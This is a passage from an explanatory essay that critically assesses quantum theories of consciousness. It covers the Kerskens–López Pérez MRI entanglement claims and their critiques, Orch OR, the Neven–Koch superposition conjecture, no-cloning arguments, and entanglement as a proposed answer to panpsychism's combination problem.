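The preprint of that paper, *Experimental evidence of non-classical brain functions* (Kerskens and López Pérez, 2018, revised until 2022), describes scans of 40 people aged 18 to 46 in a 3-tesla scanner. A pulse every 45 milliseconds tipped the protons by 45°, and each pulse produced an image of one slice of the brain. Protons in the brain need about 1.5 seconds to realign, so rapid pulses saturate them, leaving little magnetisation for the ordinary signal. The researchers did this because they expected a quantum signal to appear only when the ordinary one was weak. Between pulses they applied gradients, magnetic fields that vary across the head, in a pattern that lets through a type of signal called zero-quantum coherence.

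With each heartbeat, the signal alternated from one image to the next, and its peaks rose by up to 15%. These bursts usually lasted 180 milliseconds. They peaked about 0.3 seconds after the heart's electrical trigger and ended when blood began to leave through the veins. They appeared in all the slices, except in tissue near the fluid-filled ventricles.

The researchers then varied the settings and averaged the results over five people. The bursts disappeared when the gradient was angled at about 54.7° to the main field, the "magic angle" at which the magnetic interaction between two spins vanishes. They were strongest with 45° pulses, as theory predicts for zero-quantum coherence, whereas the ordinary signal would be strongest at about 13°. These results are good evidence that the signal involves magnetic interactions between spins.

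The evidence for a link with consciousness is much weaker. The bursts occur at about the same time as heartbeat-evoked potentials, the brain's small electrical responses to each heartbeat, but the pulse of blood also arrives then. Kerskens and López Pérez report that the pattern declined in seven participants, two of whom said they had fallen asleep, and they followed one person from waking to sleep over about 20 minutes. They noticed the decline during the study and had not set out to test for it. Sleep also changes heart rate, blood pressure and the flow of fluid through the brain. In a separate study with Arun Bokde, they found that the complexity of the bursts correlated with scores on short-term memory tests, and they proposed the signal as a marker of ageing. Arteries stiffen and memory declines with age, so a signal produced by the pulse could show the same correlation.

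### The mediator argument

The reasoning comes from two 2017 proposals for testing whether gravity is quantum, one by Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral and the other by Sougato Bose and colleagues. Two small masses would be placed near each other, each in a superposition of two places, and would interact only through gravity. If they became entangled, gravity could not be classical, because a classical intermediary can only pass along definite information, as a telephone line does, and that cannot entangle two particles that were not entangled before.

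Kerskens and López Pérez replaced gravity with an unknown brain process and the masses with water protons. If the process entangles the protons, it must be nonclassical. Because the bursts seemed to depend on being awake, they concluded that consciousness is nonclassical too.

The theorem about mediators is sound, but it applies only if the two systems do not interact directly. Protons in water are magnets and interact directly, so entanglement between them would not require a mediator. A nonclassical mediator could also be something ordinary. The electrons in a chemical bond can entangle the nuclei at its two ends, and every molecule in the brain has such electrons.

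The argument depends mainly on the premise that the protons were entangled. The researchers argued by elimination that the signal had no classical explanation, but they did not compare measurements on pairs of spins along different directions, as in a CHSH test. In an earlier version of the preprint, Kerskens and López Pérez acknowledge that a rise in zero-quantum coherence is not sufficient evidence of entanglement in living tissue, because ordinary physiological changes also alter this coherence.

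### Zero-quantum coherence without entanglement

For two spins, a zero-quantum coherence is a fixed phase relation between |↑↓⟩ and |↓↑⟩. Going from one of these states to the other flips one spin down and the other up, so the number of up spins changes by zero. The singlet has such a coherence, but so does a pair of spins that both point right:

|→⟩|→⟩ = (|↑↑⟩ + |↑↓⟩ + |↓↑⟩ + |↓↓⟩)/2

The state contains both |↑↓⟩ and |↓↑⟩, with a fixed phase between them, but each spin has its own state, so the pair is not entangled. A radio pulse that tips all the protons in a glass of water onto their sides produces such a state.

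The scanner's coil cannot detect this coherence directly. In the early 1990s Warren Warren, a chemist now at Duke University, and others found that ordinary liquids convert it into a detectable signal. A gradient winds the magnetization of the tipped protons into a striped pattern, and the stripes produce a faint magnetic field that restores part of the signal. In the quantum description, the signal is a sum over pairs of molecules that are typically many micrometres apart. Each pair contributes almost nothing, but the number of pairs is enormous. The gradients listed in the Dublin preprint correspond to a distance of about 0.1 millimetres, several hundred thousand times the width of a water molecule.

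In *Comment on: 'Experimental indications of non-classical brain function'* (2023), Warren explains that an adapted version of the classical equations for magnetisation reproduces the effect. The couplings between distant spins are too weak to create appreciable correlations between individual spins, let alone entanglement. Kerskens and López Pérez agree that this kind of long-range signal is classical, but claim that the signal they measured was too large to be of that kind.

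### How noisy the protons are

At 3 tesla and body temperature, the energy difference between a proton pointing along the magnetic field and one pointing against it is about 2×10⁻⁵ of the thermal energy. Out of 100,000 protons, roughly one more points along the field than against it. The state of two protons is therefore a mixture of an almost completely random state, with weight 1 − ε, and a more orderly state, with weight ε.

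Suppose the orderly state is a singlet. A random pair passes a test for the singlet a quarter of the time, so the mixture passes with probability

1/4 + 3ε/4

The pair is entangled only if this is above 1/2, which requires ε to be above 1/3. No other choice of orderly state lowers that threshold. For two protons in the scanner, ε is about 2×10⁻⁵, roughly 17,000 times too small. Radio pulses cannot increase ε, because they rotate the state without making it less random. According to Warren, a pair of coupled protons would have to be colder than about 10 millikelvin to become entangled.

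This bound applies only to pairs. In 1999 Samuel Braunstein and colleagues proved that any sufficiently random state of N spins has no entanglement, but the amount of order their proof allows shrinks exponentially as N grows. Very large groups of protons might therefore be entangled even when pairs are not. In 2005 Terri Yu, Kenneth Brown and Isaac Chuang calculated that, in a typical laboratory magnet, at least about 22,000 protons would have to take part. The bounds also assume that the protons start near thermal equilibrium, so they might not apply if a brain process made the protons far more orderly. Kerskens and López Pérez suggest that something like this happens, but they give no mechanism in the 2022 preprint.

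In *Evidence for Bures–Wasserstein Boundary Dynamics in the Living Human Brain*, Kerskens (2025) accepts that the test for entangled pairs cannot succeed at body temperature. He now interprets the bursts as mainly double-quantum coherence, a phase relation between |↑↑⟩ and |↓↓⟩, which the pulses partly convert into a signal the scanner can detect. He proposes a test for entanglement among many protons but says the calculation it needs is unfinished. He also grants that classical noise acting on both groups of protons could produce the kind of correlations he infers. By his own account, then, he has not established the entanglement that the mediator argument depends on.

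### Was the signal too large to be classical?

The preprint's case for a nonclassical signal rests largely on the signal's size. The strongest zero-quantum signals measured in simple fluids at 4 tesla were about 5% of the ordinary signal, and Kerskens and López Pérez expected their own sequence to produce weaker ones. Bursts of up to 15% therefore seemed too large to be classical.

The two percentages probably have different baselines. The preprint describes a rise of up to 15% in a signal that was already saturated. The usual formula for the strength of a saturated signal, as a fraction of the full magnetisation, is

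sin α × (1 − E)/(1 − E cos α), where E = e^(−T_R/T₁)

Here α is the 45° tip angle, T_R is the 45 milliseconds between pulses, and T₁ is the 1.5 seconds the protons need to realign. The result is about 7%, and 15% of that is about 1%.

| Signal | Share of the full signal |
|---|---|
| Burst, if the 15% is a rise in the saturated signal | about 1% |
| Kerskens's later ceiling for classical processes | about 2.5% |
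| Largest zero-quantum signal measured in simple fluids | about 5% |
| Theoretical maximum for a simple liquid, according to Warren | 41% |

The ceiling in the second row comes from *A Thermodynamic SU(1,1) Witness Framework* (Kerskens, 2026), which compares it with a burst of 15% of the full magnetisation. The ceiling is doubtful. Kerskens estimates it as (2π × 5 × 0.005)², from a coupling of 5 hertz that acts for 5 milliseconds, but the pulses in the experiment were 45 milliseconds apart. With 45 milliseconds, the formula gives 200%, which is more than the full magnetisation and so sets no limit. He also says that exceeding the ceiling would exclude only a restricted class of classical mechanisms, and only if the ordinary decay time of the signal, T2*, stays constant during the burst. The preprint relies on other groups' measurements for this last condition.

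Warren adds that nobody can calculate the classical signal accurately for a brain, because it depends on how the magnetisation varies over micrometres and each image point covers a volume thousands of times larger. Failing to simulate the signal is therefore weak evidence that it is quantum. Warren also says the published paper leaves out the gradient strength and contradicts itself about the pulse sequence, so the experiment cannot be reproduced. The preprint, however, gives the gradients and a link to the data.

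Kerskens and López Pérez answered in their *Reply to Comment* (2023) that the observations were "certainly not generated by interactions based on the iMQC model", meaning the classical long-range effect. If they are right, they have excluded one classical explanation, but others remain, including the heartbeat itself.

### Flow, pulsation and the experiments that would decide

Ma and Wang stress pulsation and flow as possible causes of the signal. They attribute this argument to Warren, but Warren's comment does not make it. Movement is a serious possibility because a saturated slice is very sensitive to it. A proton entering from outside the slice has not been through the earlier pulses and gives about ten times as much signal as one already there, so replacing only about 1.6% of the protons with fresh ones would raise the signal by 15%. In a slice 3.5 millimetres thick, a tissue shift of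 about 0.06 millimetres would replace that many, and the heartbeat can move brain tissue that far.

Two of the original controls count against this explanation. When the researchers increased the slice thickness from 3 to 7 millimetres, the relative size of the burst did not change significantly, although the effect of fresh protons should have fallen by more than half. Four participants also held their breath, which increases blood flow to the brain, and this did not change the bursts. But they were meant to do so for only 20 seconds, and in the recording shown the volunteer moved after 17. The dependence on the magic angle is also hard to explain by movement alone, though movement could still modulate a classical signal from distant spins.

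Ma and Wang recommend running the same sequence on phantoms (inanimate test objects), changing its settings, and scanning people under deep anaesthesia or after death. A motionless phantom or a dead brain has no pulse, so we would learn little from finding no heartbeat bursts in either. A gel with fluid pumped through it once a second would be a better test. If it produced bursts that depended on angle and pulse strength in the same way, the brain's bursts would need no quantum explanation.

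Experiments with anaesthesia need similar care because it changes blood pressure and breathing. An experimenter could compare propofol, which usually lowers blood pressure, with ketamine, which usually raises it. Bursts that disappeared under both drugs would be more interesting than bursts that varied with the strength of the pulse.

Repeating the experiment at 7 tesla instead of 3 would test another of Kerskens's arguments. He says the bursts grow in proportion to the magnetisation, whereas the classical long-range signal grows with its square. After correction for the faster loss of signal at high field, the bursts should be about 2.3 times stronger if he is right and about 5.4 times stronger if they are the classical long-range signal. Even a result in his favour would rule out only that long-range effect.

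### Replication and later use

Ma and Wang found no independent peer-reviewed replication as of April 2026, and none appears to have been published since. Kerskens's later papers reinterpret the 2022 data. In a conference talk, *Theoretical advances and physiological insights from experimental indications of non-classical brain functions*, Kerskens linked the signal to pulses of blood and cerebrospinal fluid and speculated that the flow creates analogues of black holes and wormholes. He attributed the loss of the signal in sleep to a change in how fluid clears waste from the brain, but such a change could also make a classical flow signal disappear.

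Some supporters of quantum consciousness treat the result as much firmer than this. In a 2025 paper on microtubules, Wiest calls it direct physical evidence of a macroscopic entangled state in the living human brain, and uses it to argue that entanglement unifies experience. But the scanner records signals from protons in water. Even if those protons were entangled, that would not show that tubulin is in a superposition or that gravity collapses it.

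## Experience assigned to quantum events

Even if researchers confirmed an entangled state in a living brain, that would not explain why the person or animal experiences anything. Some theorists respond that experience, or a precursor of it, is already present in quantum events, so the brain only has to organise it.

### What physics leaves out

Panpsychists hold that basic physical things, such as electrons, have some extremely simple kind of experience, which is as fundamental as their charge. They do not claim that electrons think or worry. Panprotopsychists hold that basic things have properties that are not experiences but make up experience when combined in the right way.

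The main argument for both views goes back to Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington in the 1920s. Physics describes what matter does, but not what it is in itself, just as the rules of chess describe how a bishop moves but not what it is made of. An electron's charge is its tendency to repel other electrons and attract protons, and its mass is its resistance to acceleration and its pull on other masses. Each of us also knows one piece of matter, our own brain, from the inside, and what we find there is experience. Perhaps, then, experience or something like it is the inner nature of all matter. On this view, experience does not compete with physical causes, because it is the thing whose behaviour physics describes.

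At most, the argument exposes a gap in the physical description of matter, which something unknown and quite unlike experience might fill. Some philosophers deny that there is a gap, because they think matter consists entirely of structure and relations. A brain is also an unusual piece of matter to generalise from. Panprotopsychism avoids the odd idea that electrons have experiences, but it has to explain how properties that are not experiences can produce one, which looks like the hard problem again. Panpsychism and panprotopsychism also both face the combination problem of explaining how large numbers of small experiences, or their precursors, could add up to one mind.

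This argument doesn't depend on quantum mechanics and would work equally well in Newton's physics. *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025) connects it to quantum mechanics by starting from quantum states and the events that occur when systems interact. The paper calls some form of panprotopsychism "extremely plausible" if experiments find robust entangled states in the brain that interact with the firing of neurons. But such a discovery would concern a mechanism, and a materialist could accept it as easily as the discovery of a new ion channel.

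### Collapses as occasions of experience

Orch OR's account of experience comes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who argued in the 1920s that the world consists of events rather than lasting things. Each basic event, or "occasion of experience", takes in the events before it, unites them into something new, and then ends. A stone or a person is a long pattern of such occasions.

Hameroff and Penrose identify these occasions with objective reductions, the collapses that Penrose attributes to gravity. Closer To Truth's *Penrose-Hameroff's Orchestrated Objective Reduction* reports Hameroff's view that such collapses happen everywhere, so that "proto-conscious, undifferentiated moments are ubiquitous in the universe". In their theory, these moments lack continuity, memory and context, and only the orchestrated collapses in neurons are full conscious experiences. Ma and Wang explain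 that the theory places qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red) in the geometry of spacetime, and that each collapse gives access to them.

This differs from ordinary panpsychism in assigning experience to events rather than to particles. Most panpsychists hold that an electron always has experience, just as it always has charge. For Hameroff and Penrose, an electron has proto-conscious moments only when it takes part in a collapse. By their formula, a single carbon nucleus in a superposition of two places would have one such moment in about 300,000 years.

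Panpsychists usually accept existing physics and add a claim about what underlies it, but Penrose wants to add a non-computable law for collapse to physics itself. Hameroff and Penrose therefore distinguish their view from materialism, in which consciousness has no distinctive role, and from dualism, which puts consciousness outside science. Experiments can test their physics, and the search for collapse radiation tested one version of it.

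However, the theory postulates experience without explaining it. The formula predicts when a collapse happens, and the missing law would determine which alternative survives. Neither implies that a collapse feels like anything. Radioactive atoms also decay spontaneously, with an average lifetime, and nobody infers that the decay is an experience. Ma and Wang ask which collapses in microtubules would be the redness of red, and find no rule that would answer this.

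Orchestration does not fill this gap. If a brain's collapses differ from a stone's in carrying organised information, then organisation turns proto-consciousness into consciousness. Classical theories also try to explain consciousness by organised information, but without collapse. Hameroff and Penrose still need a reason to think that the organised events must be collapses. Their main reason is Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, which most logicians reject.

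### Experience when a superposition forms

Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, reverse Penrose's proposal by suggesting that a conscious moment occurs when a superposition forms rather than when it collapses. Hartmut Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory. His co-author Christof Koch argued with Klaus Hepp in 2006 that brains do not seem to use the special features of quantum mechanics. Koch remains sceptical but wants to test the idea.

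Their reason for the reversal is a problem about entangled qubits. Suppose that three qubits are in the state

(|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2

and that a measurement on one of them collapses the state of all three. If only the qubit that someone measures first has an experience, then relativity causes trouble, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which measurement came first. If all three have an experience, Alice could measure or leave alone a series of qubits on Earth and so give their partners on Mars a pattern of experiences in Morse code. The message would travel faster than light.

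In the published reviews of *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, a referee objected that entanglement cannot carry signals. The team replied that Penrose's proposal goes beyond textbook quantum mechanics and so reopens the question. That is fair, but a message reaches Mars only if someone there can report the experiences, and experiences that leave no physical trace carry no signal. The objection would threaten Penrose's proposal only if every entangled part feels the collapse and can also report it.

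The reversed proposal may have the same problem. Suppose that Alice does not measure her qubit but applies an operation that turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The three qubits are then in the state

(|000⟩ + |100⟩ + |011⟩ − |111⟩)/2

This is a new superposition. Neven and colleagues also claim that entanglement unifies experience, so all three qubits, including those on Mars, should immediately share the new moment of experience. But they say that changes spread no faster than light, which makes it unclear in what sense distant qubits share one experience.

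The team adopts Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, in which the wave function never collapses and every alternative occurs in its own branch of the world. Each branch contains one definite experience. They illustrate this with three qubits that start in the state |000⟩:

| New state | Experience |
|---|---|
| 111 | none, because no superposition forms |
| Superposition of 100, 010 and 001 | one of the three, with the usual quantum probabilities |
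| First qubit stays 0, the others in a superposition of 10 and 01 | 10 or 01, for the second and third qubits |
| Each qubit in its own superposition | three separate experiences, each of 0 or 1 |

The table assumes that 0 and 1 are the correct alternatives. A spin in the state |→⟩ is a superposition of up and down, but not of right and left, so whether a superposition has formed depends on the description. Neven and colleagues reply that interactions between systems pick out the correct alternatives, citing work by David Deutsch and Wojciech Zurek. Zurek's account relies on decoherence, but Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) point out in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that small coherent systems do not settle on preferred alternatives in this way. It is unclear what would decide whether there is an experience in those systems, which are the simplest cases in the table.

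The team uses the many-worlds interpretation to explain why a person sees one result rather than several at once. The interpretation does not explain why the person experiences anything, and the team presents the link between superposition and experience as a conjecture.

They also suggest that an organism may be able to choose which of the superposed alternatives it will experience. Things that help an animal survive tend to feel pleasant, and harmful things tend to hurt. They argue that evolution could not have produced this match if fixed laws or chance determined behaviour, because feelings would then make no difference. But if a feeling is the brain process that steers the animal, as many materialists hold, it makes a difference even in a deterministic brain. Such a choice also fits badly with many-worlds, in which every alternative occurs and nobody selects one.

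### Linking a brain to a quantum processor

The team's main proposed test is to entangle a person's brain with a quantum computer and see whether the person's experience becomes richer. Each added qubit doubles the number of dimensions in the joint quantum state, so linking ten qubits to the brain would multiply that number by 1,024. If experience depends on superposition, the team expects the person to notice the change.

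No one can build this link. Nobody knows which parts of the brain would serve as qubits, and Neven and colleagues decline to choose among the candidates. Existing brain–computer interfaces carry classical signals, but this link would have to preserve coherence between warm tissue and a processor. In Scientific American's *Experiments Prepare to Test Whether Consciousness Arises from Quantum Weirdness* (2024), Neven and Koch write that current quantum computers run 10,000 times colder than room temperature. They suggest that future quantum sensors based on defects in diamond, combined with methods that control neurons with light, might help.

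Even with the link in place, the result would be hard to interpret. A person's report is a physical event in the brain. If the brain and the chip are entangled but no longer interacting, every measurement on the brain alone gives the same statistics as if the chip had disturbed it at random, so the reports would not differ either. While the two are still interacting, the chip could change the report, but so could an ordinary electrode. The experimenters would need a comparison in which the chip affects the brain just as strongly but incoherently. It would be remarkable if only the coherent link produced richer reports, but the link might simply have changed how the brain works.

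A preparatory experiment is more practical. The team would connect two well-understood qubits to a piece of biological material, such as a microtubule, a nerve cell or a brain organoid (a small cluster of neurons grown from stem cells), with no direct link between the qubits. If the qubits became entangled, that would show that the material is not classical. Kerskens and López Pérez applied the same mediator argument to their MRI signal, but here the experimenters could measure the entanglement directly. The experiment would test the physics of tissue, not consciousness.

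Only the simplest experiment had begun by August 2024, a repeat of the xenon isotope study using fruit flies and brain organoids. Xenon does not fully anaesthetise flies at normal pressure, so the team planned to measure the pressure at which each isotope immobilises them. An organoid can show whether isotopes change the electrical activity of neurons, but it cannot report an experience and has no reflex whose loss would indicate anaesthesia. No results appear to have been published by late 2026. In the Allen Institute's *Quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness* (2024), Koch called linking a brain to a quantum computer "total science fiction right now", and he does not expect to see it in his lifetime.

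### Private states and private experiences

In *Hard Problem and Free Will* (2020), the physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Federico Faggin, who helped to design the first commercial microprocessor, postulate that consciousness is a system's experience of its own information. They take it to be true in principle that other people cannot have your experience. Because anyone can read and copy classical information without disturbing it, they conclude that the information in experience must be quantum.

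Quantum states really do resist copying. Suppose that a machine copies the state of one spin onto a blank spin, and that it works for up and for down. It turns |↑⟩ and a blank into |↑↑⟩, and |↓⟩ and a blank into |↓↓⟩. The Schrödinger equation acts on each term of a superposition separately, so if the first spin is in the state |→⟩ = (|↑⟩ + |↓⟩)/√2, the machine produces

(|↑↑⟩ + |↓↓⟩)/√2

A true copy would be |→⟩|→⟩, in which the spins are not entangled, but the machine has entangled them. Under the no-cloning theorem, no device can copy every unknown quantum state. A device can still copy states from a known list of perfectly distinguishable ones, such as up and down, which is why classical information is easy to copy.

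Measurement does not get around the theorem, because a single measurement reveals little and usually changes the state. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can extract more than n bits from n qubits. D'Ariano and Faggin also give a limit for someone who measures M copies of an unknown state and uses the results to prepare a new one. On average, the new state passes a test for the original with a probability of at most

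(M + 1)/(M + d)

Here d is the number of perfectly distinguishable states the system has. For one copy of a single spin, d is 2 and the limit is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a random guess. For one copy of ten qubits, d is 1,024 and the limit is about 0.2%.

*Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (2025) similarly argues that quantum physics must replace classical physics as the basis of experience, because classical physics makes everything observable and experiences are not observable. Both arguments infer an identity from a shared feature, privacy, but quantum states and experiences are not private in the same way. A quantum state is private only if it is unknown. A physicist who has prepared a million spins in the state |→⟩ can tell everyone what that state is, and others can prepare the same state. If experience were private in this way, a full description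 of the state would remove the privacy. But the hard problem arises because someone could know everything physical about your brain and apparently still not know what your headache is like.

Copying an experience is also different from sharing it. If a machine made a perfect duplicate of you while you had a headache, the duplicate would have a headache too, but you would not feel the duplicate's. The same is true of a classical duplicate, so a classical theory can also account for this kind of privacy.

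The no-cloning theorem would be more relevant to whether anyone could copy a person. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that perfect copying could be impossible in principle only if something essential in the brain is quantum, because a machine could read classical information without disturbing it. *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) assumes that something essential is quantum, and concludes that nobody could split into two people who are both identical to the original. If a person depends only on how neurons connect and fire, the theorem would not prevent copying.

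D'Ariano and Faggin hold that memory is classical and that a person can store an experience better by preparing its quantum state several times "with attention". Adlam and colleagues object that repeating the preparation conflicts with no-cloning. A system can repeat a state if it has a recipe for it, but then classical information already specifies the state. If the states come from a fixed set of distinguishable alternatives, they are not really quantum either, and the theory loses its reason for treating experience as quantum.

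D'Ariano and Faggin acknowledge that their basic principle may seem ad hoc, and reply that physicists introduced mass and charge in the same way. But mass and charge are justified by the measurements they predict, and the tests D'Ariano and Faggin propose would give their principle weaker support. One test would use the formula above to infer d from how well people recall a brief experience, but people forget for many ordinary reasons, and any imperfect score would give some value of d. They also suggest that the two ways of seeing a Magic Eye picture, in which a hidden shape looks hollow or raised depending on whether the viewer's eyes cross or diverge, exclude each other as quantum measurements do. But the position of the eyes already explains why nobody sees both at once. A Bell test on two parts of a brain 3 centimetres apart would be much stronger evidence, but the measurements would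 have to finish within a tenth of a nanosecond.

### Stones, thermostats and quantum computers

Chalmers suggested in 1995 that a thermostat might have a very simple experience, because it processes a little information. Others treat thermostats as clearly not conscious, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses one as a basic check on its method for estimating whether a system is conscious. On the quantum proposals, any experience would depend on the physics of the thermostat's atoms, not on its control of the heating.

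| | Stone or thermostat | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Hameroff and Penrose | countless unconnected proto-conscious moments | none from the calculation itself, some when someone measures it |
| Neven and colleagues | countless tiny experiences | one whenever a superposition forms, unified if its qubits are entangled |
| D'Ariano and Faggin | no single mind | a mind while its qubits are isolated and entangled |

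In Hameroff and Penrose's theory, a quantum computer is a poor candidate for consciousness because its qubits displace so little mass. Even if a thousand ytterbium ions, each as heavy as 14 carbon atoms, were all in one superposition of two places, it would last nearly four years according to the collapse formula. Real machines that use ions store information mainly in the ions' internal states, which move far less mass, so a user would read out the result long before gravity caused a collapse.

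Neven and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They think that consciousness needs a quantum computer and that ordinary computers "may never become conscious". But superpositions also form constantly among the electrons in an ordinary chip, so by their own conjecture many small experiences occur in the chip. They can still deny that these experiences have anything to do with the program it is running. But a brain would also need a connection between its superpositions and its thoughts, and nobody has found one.

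D'Ariano and Faggin require a mind to be in a pure state, meaning one that is not entangled with anything outside it. An isolated hydrogen atom meets this condition because its electron and proton are entangled only with each other. They also define free will as unpredictability that does not come from ignorance, which would make the random result of measuring such an atom a free choice. A stone has no mind of its own because its atoms are entangled with the surrounding air and light, and the same reasoning applies to a warm brain. D'Ariano and Faggin need a quantum state that lasts about a second, roughly the time it takes to form an experience, but Tegmark estimates that a superposition in a microtubule lasts 10⁻¹³ seconds, so by their criterion a well-isolated quantum computer is a better candidate for a mind than a human brain.

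Fisher's proposal has no such consequences, because it concerns only how neurons fire.

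## Can entanglement join small experiences into one?

If every collapse or superposition comes with a small experience, a brain contains countless of them, yet a person seems to have one experience at a time. Panpsychists have to explain how the small experiences combine. Some theorists think entanglement joins them, and for a few this is the main reason to propose quantum effects in the brain.

### The combination problem

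In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James described the difficulty of joining small experiences into one. He argued that however closely a hundred feelings are packed together, each remains the same feeling, "shut in its own skin, windowless". If a feeling that belonged to the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could have deduced it from the others. James also imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. No matter how hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

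The philosopher William Seager named this the combination problem in 1995. In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers divides it into several questions. He asks how small subjects could make up a larger one, how the few basic properties in physics could supply enough basic qualities for all the colours, smells and sounds that people experience, and why the layout of a visual field looks nothing like the layout of the brain. He also asks why experience is unified and why it stops where it does. He thinks a solution has to deal with all of these questions.

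James's argument is awkward for the many panpsychists who reject materialism because they can conceive of a being physically identical to a person but without experience. They can about as easily conceive of a brain whose particles all have tiny experiences while the brain as a whole has none. Panprotopsychists have no small subjects to combine, but they still have to explain how things that are not subjects make up a subject. Chalmers adds that materialists have a combination problem at least as hard, since panpsychists can use everything that materialists can to solve it.

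### The argument from entanglement

The quantum answer runs roughly like this:

1. The states of the parts of an entangled system, taken one at a time, do not fix the state of the whole.
2. A unified experience is likewise more than a collection of smaller ones. Seeing a red cup is more than seeing red and, separately, seeing the shape of a cup.
3. In classical physics the states of the parts always fix the state of the whole, so a classical brain contains nothing that matches a unified experience.
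4. Experience, or its precursor, belongs to whatever has a basic physical state of its own.
5. Some large part of a waking brain is in one entangled state.

So that part of the brain could be a single subject with a single experience.

Ian Marshall gave an early version of this idea in a 1989 abstract, reprinted in Improbable Research's *Trendy Jargon All Into One Pot* (2012). He argued that consciousness is too unified and too complex for any classical system. As its basis he proposed a Bose–Einstein condensate, in which many particles are in the same state, maintained by Fröhlich's pumped vibrations. This is not an ideal example of entanglement, because in the simplest condensate each particle has its own state, identical to the others', and the particles are not entangled.

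Later versions rely on entanglement itself. Simon identifies the unified whole with a large entangled state of spins. *Beyond the Stalemate* (2014) suggests that attention shifts as different sets of quantum variables in the brain become entangled. Wiest has made the fullest case, using Orch OR, and believes Penrose and Hameroff meant the same thing when they said their theory solves the binding problem.

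The physical evidence for a brain-wide entangled state is poor (see earlier sections). But the argument that entanglement joins small experiences into one could fail even if such a state exists, so it is still worth testing on that assumption.

### What the singlet contributes

Compare two pairs of spins, one in the singlet and the other in the state

(|↑↓⟩ + |↓↑⟩)/√2

In both pairs, each spin alone gives 50:50 results in every direction, so the spins in one pair are exactly like those in the other. But if an experimenter measures both spins in a pair horizontally, the singlet always gives opposite results and the other pair always gives equal ones. A complete description of each spin therefore leaves out something true of the pair. The premise about entangled systems means only this, and it is correct.

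The Schrödinger equation predicts the entangled state from two separate spins and a rule for how they interact, so entanglement does not mean that the pair has a property physics can't explain. Seager (2010), in *Panpsychism, Aggregation and Combinatorial Infusion*, counts this in favour of the idea. If panpsychists needed an unexplained extra law to get from small experiences to large ones, they might as well have used such a law to get from ordinary matter to experience, without adopting panpsychism.

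The singlet is a poor model of a unified experience in another way. The pair has a definite state, but neither spin does. Someone who sees a red cup sees a definite colour and a definite shape at once. If one spin stood for the colour and the other for the shape, both would need definite values, as in |↑↑⟩, and the spins would then not be entangled. A defender could say that colour and shape are both properties of the whole state, not of two separate parts. But the original puzzle was that different parts of the brain handle colour and shape, and entanglement was supposed to join their contributions.

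### Would it give consciousness causal power?

Wiest also claims that entanglement explains how consciousness could have evolved. He argues that a classical whole does nothing beyond what its parts already do. A complete account of the air molecules in a tornado, for example, would predict the same damage without mentioning the tornado. If experience belonged to a classical pattern of firing neurons, it would likewise have no effects of its own, and natural selection could not have favoured it. But a description that leaves out an entangled whole gives wrong predictions. Entangled brain states can therefore have effects as wholes, and Wiest thinks the experiences that go with them can be useful.

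Tegmark argues that classical physics does have such wholes. A guitar string's vibration involves the entire string, and a physicist can describe the string by its vibrations instead of its points. He suggests that thoughts are spread-out patterns of this kind and that there is no binding problem. Wiest answers that the classical physicist can always go back to describing the points. That is true, but a whole can consist of its parts and still have effects. A tornado takes the roof off a house whether or not someone could have predicted it from the air molecules.

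Entanglement can help two players coordinate in a game where they cannot communicate. Each player receives a random bit, 0 or 1, and answers with a bit. They win if their answers match, unless both received a 1, when their answers must differ. Players with preset strategies win at most 75% of the time. Players who share singlets can reach 1/2 + 2√2/8, or about 85%, which is the CHSH limit in another form. Two parts of a brain that shared entanglement could coordinate in the same way. But players who can communicate can win every time, and parts of a brain can communicate, usually within a few hundredths of a second.

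Wiest relies more on an argument about memory. He says a standard classical network of 100 model neurons reliably stores 15 or 20 patterns, while a quantum memory could hold exponentially more. Retrieving them is harder because of the limits on measuring and copying quantum states, and a brain would have to rebuild the memory after each recall.

Even a large quantum advantage would belong to the physical state, not to the experience. Wiest accepts that experience does not act on matter, but postulates that a state of this kind cannot occur in our universe without experience. A panpsychist who thinks the brain is classical could postulate the same about a pattern of neural firing. Wiest replies that such a pattern isn't a real whole, so the claim about causal power is only as strong as the claim about unity. He also concedes that an entangled brain without experience may still be conceivable.

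### Where the whole would end

Entanglement does well with one version of the boundary problem. Seager points out that your brain minus 100,000 scattered neurons would presumably be conscious if it existed alone. Why, then, doesn't your head contain a vast number of nearly identical people, one for each way of leaving out a few neurons? Suppose that three qubits are in the state

(|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2

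If you leave out the third, the other two are an ordinary 50:50 mixture of 00 and 11. They are not entangled with each other and have no complete state of their own, so they would not be a second subject inside the first.

The outer boundary is the trouble. Suppose that two spins in a brain form a singlet, and a passing water molecule moves in one way (w₁) if they are up-down and in another (w₂) if they are down-up. The result is

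(|↑↓⟩|w₁⟩ − |↓↑⟩|w₂⟩)/√2

If the two motions are completely distinguishable, the spins by themselves are now in an ordinary mixture, but the spins and the molecule together have one entangled state. The molecule then hits others, and the entanglement spreads through the skull and the air to the walls of the room. This process is decoherence, and it makes the entangled whole larger, although it is usually described as the destruction of a quantum state. Wiest himself quotes a description of it as "delocalized coherence". If the subject of experience is whatever has a state of its own, then within a tiny fraction of a second the subject includes the room.

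Wiest has two replies. The first is that a brain "averages out" its entanglement with its surroundings, because quantum amplitudes can cancel. But amplitudes cancel only between histories that end in exactly the same state of everything involved. Once a water molecule has moved differently in two histories, they end in different states, so their amplitudes cannot cancel.

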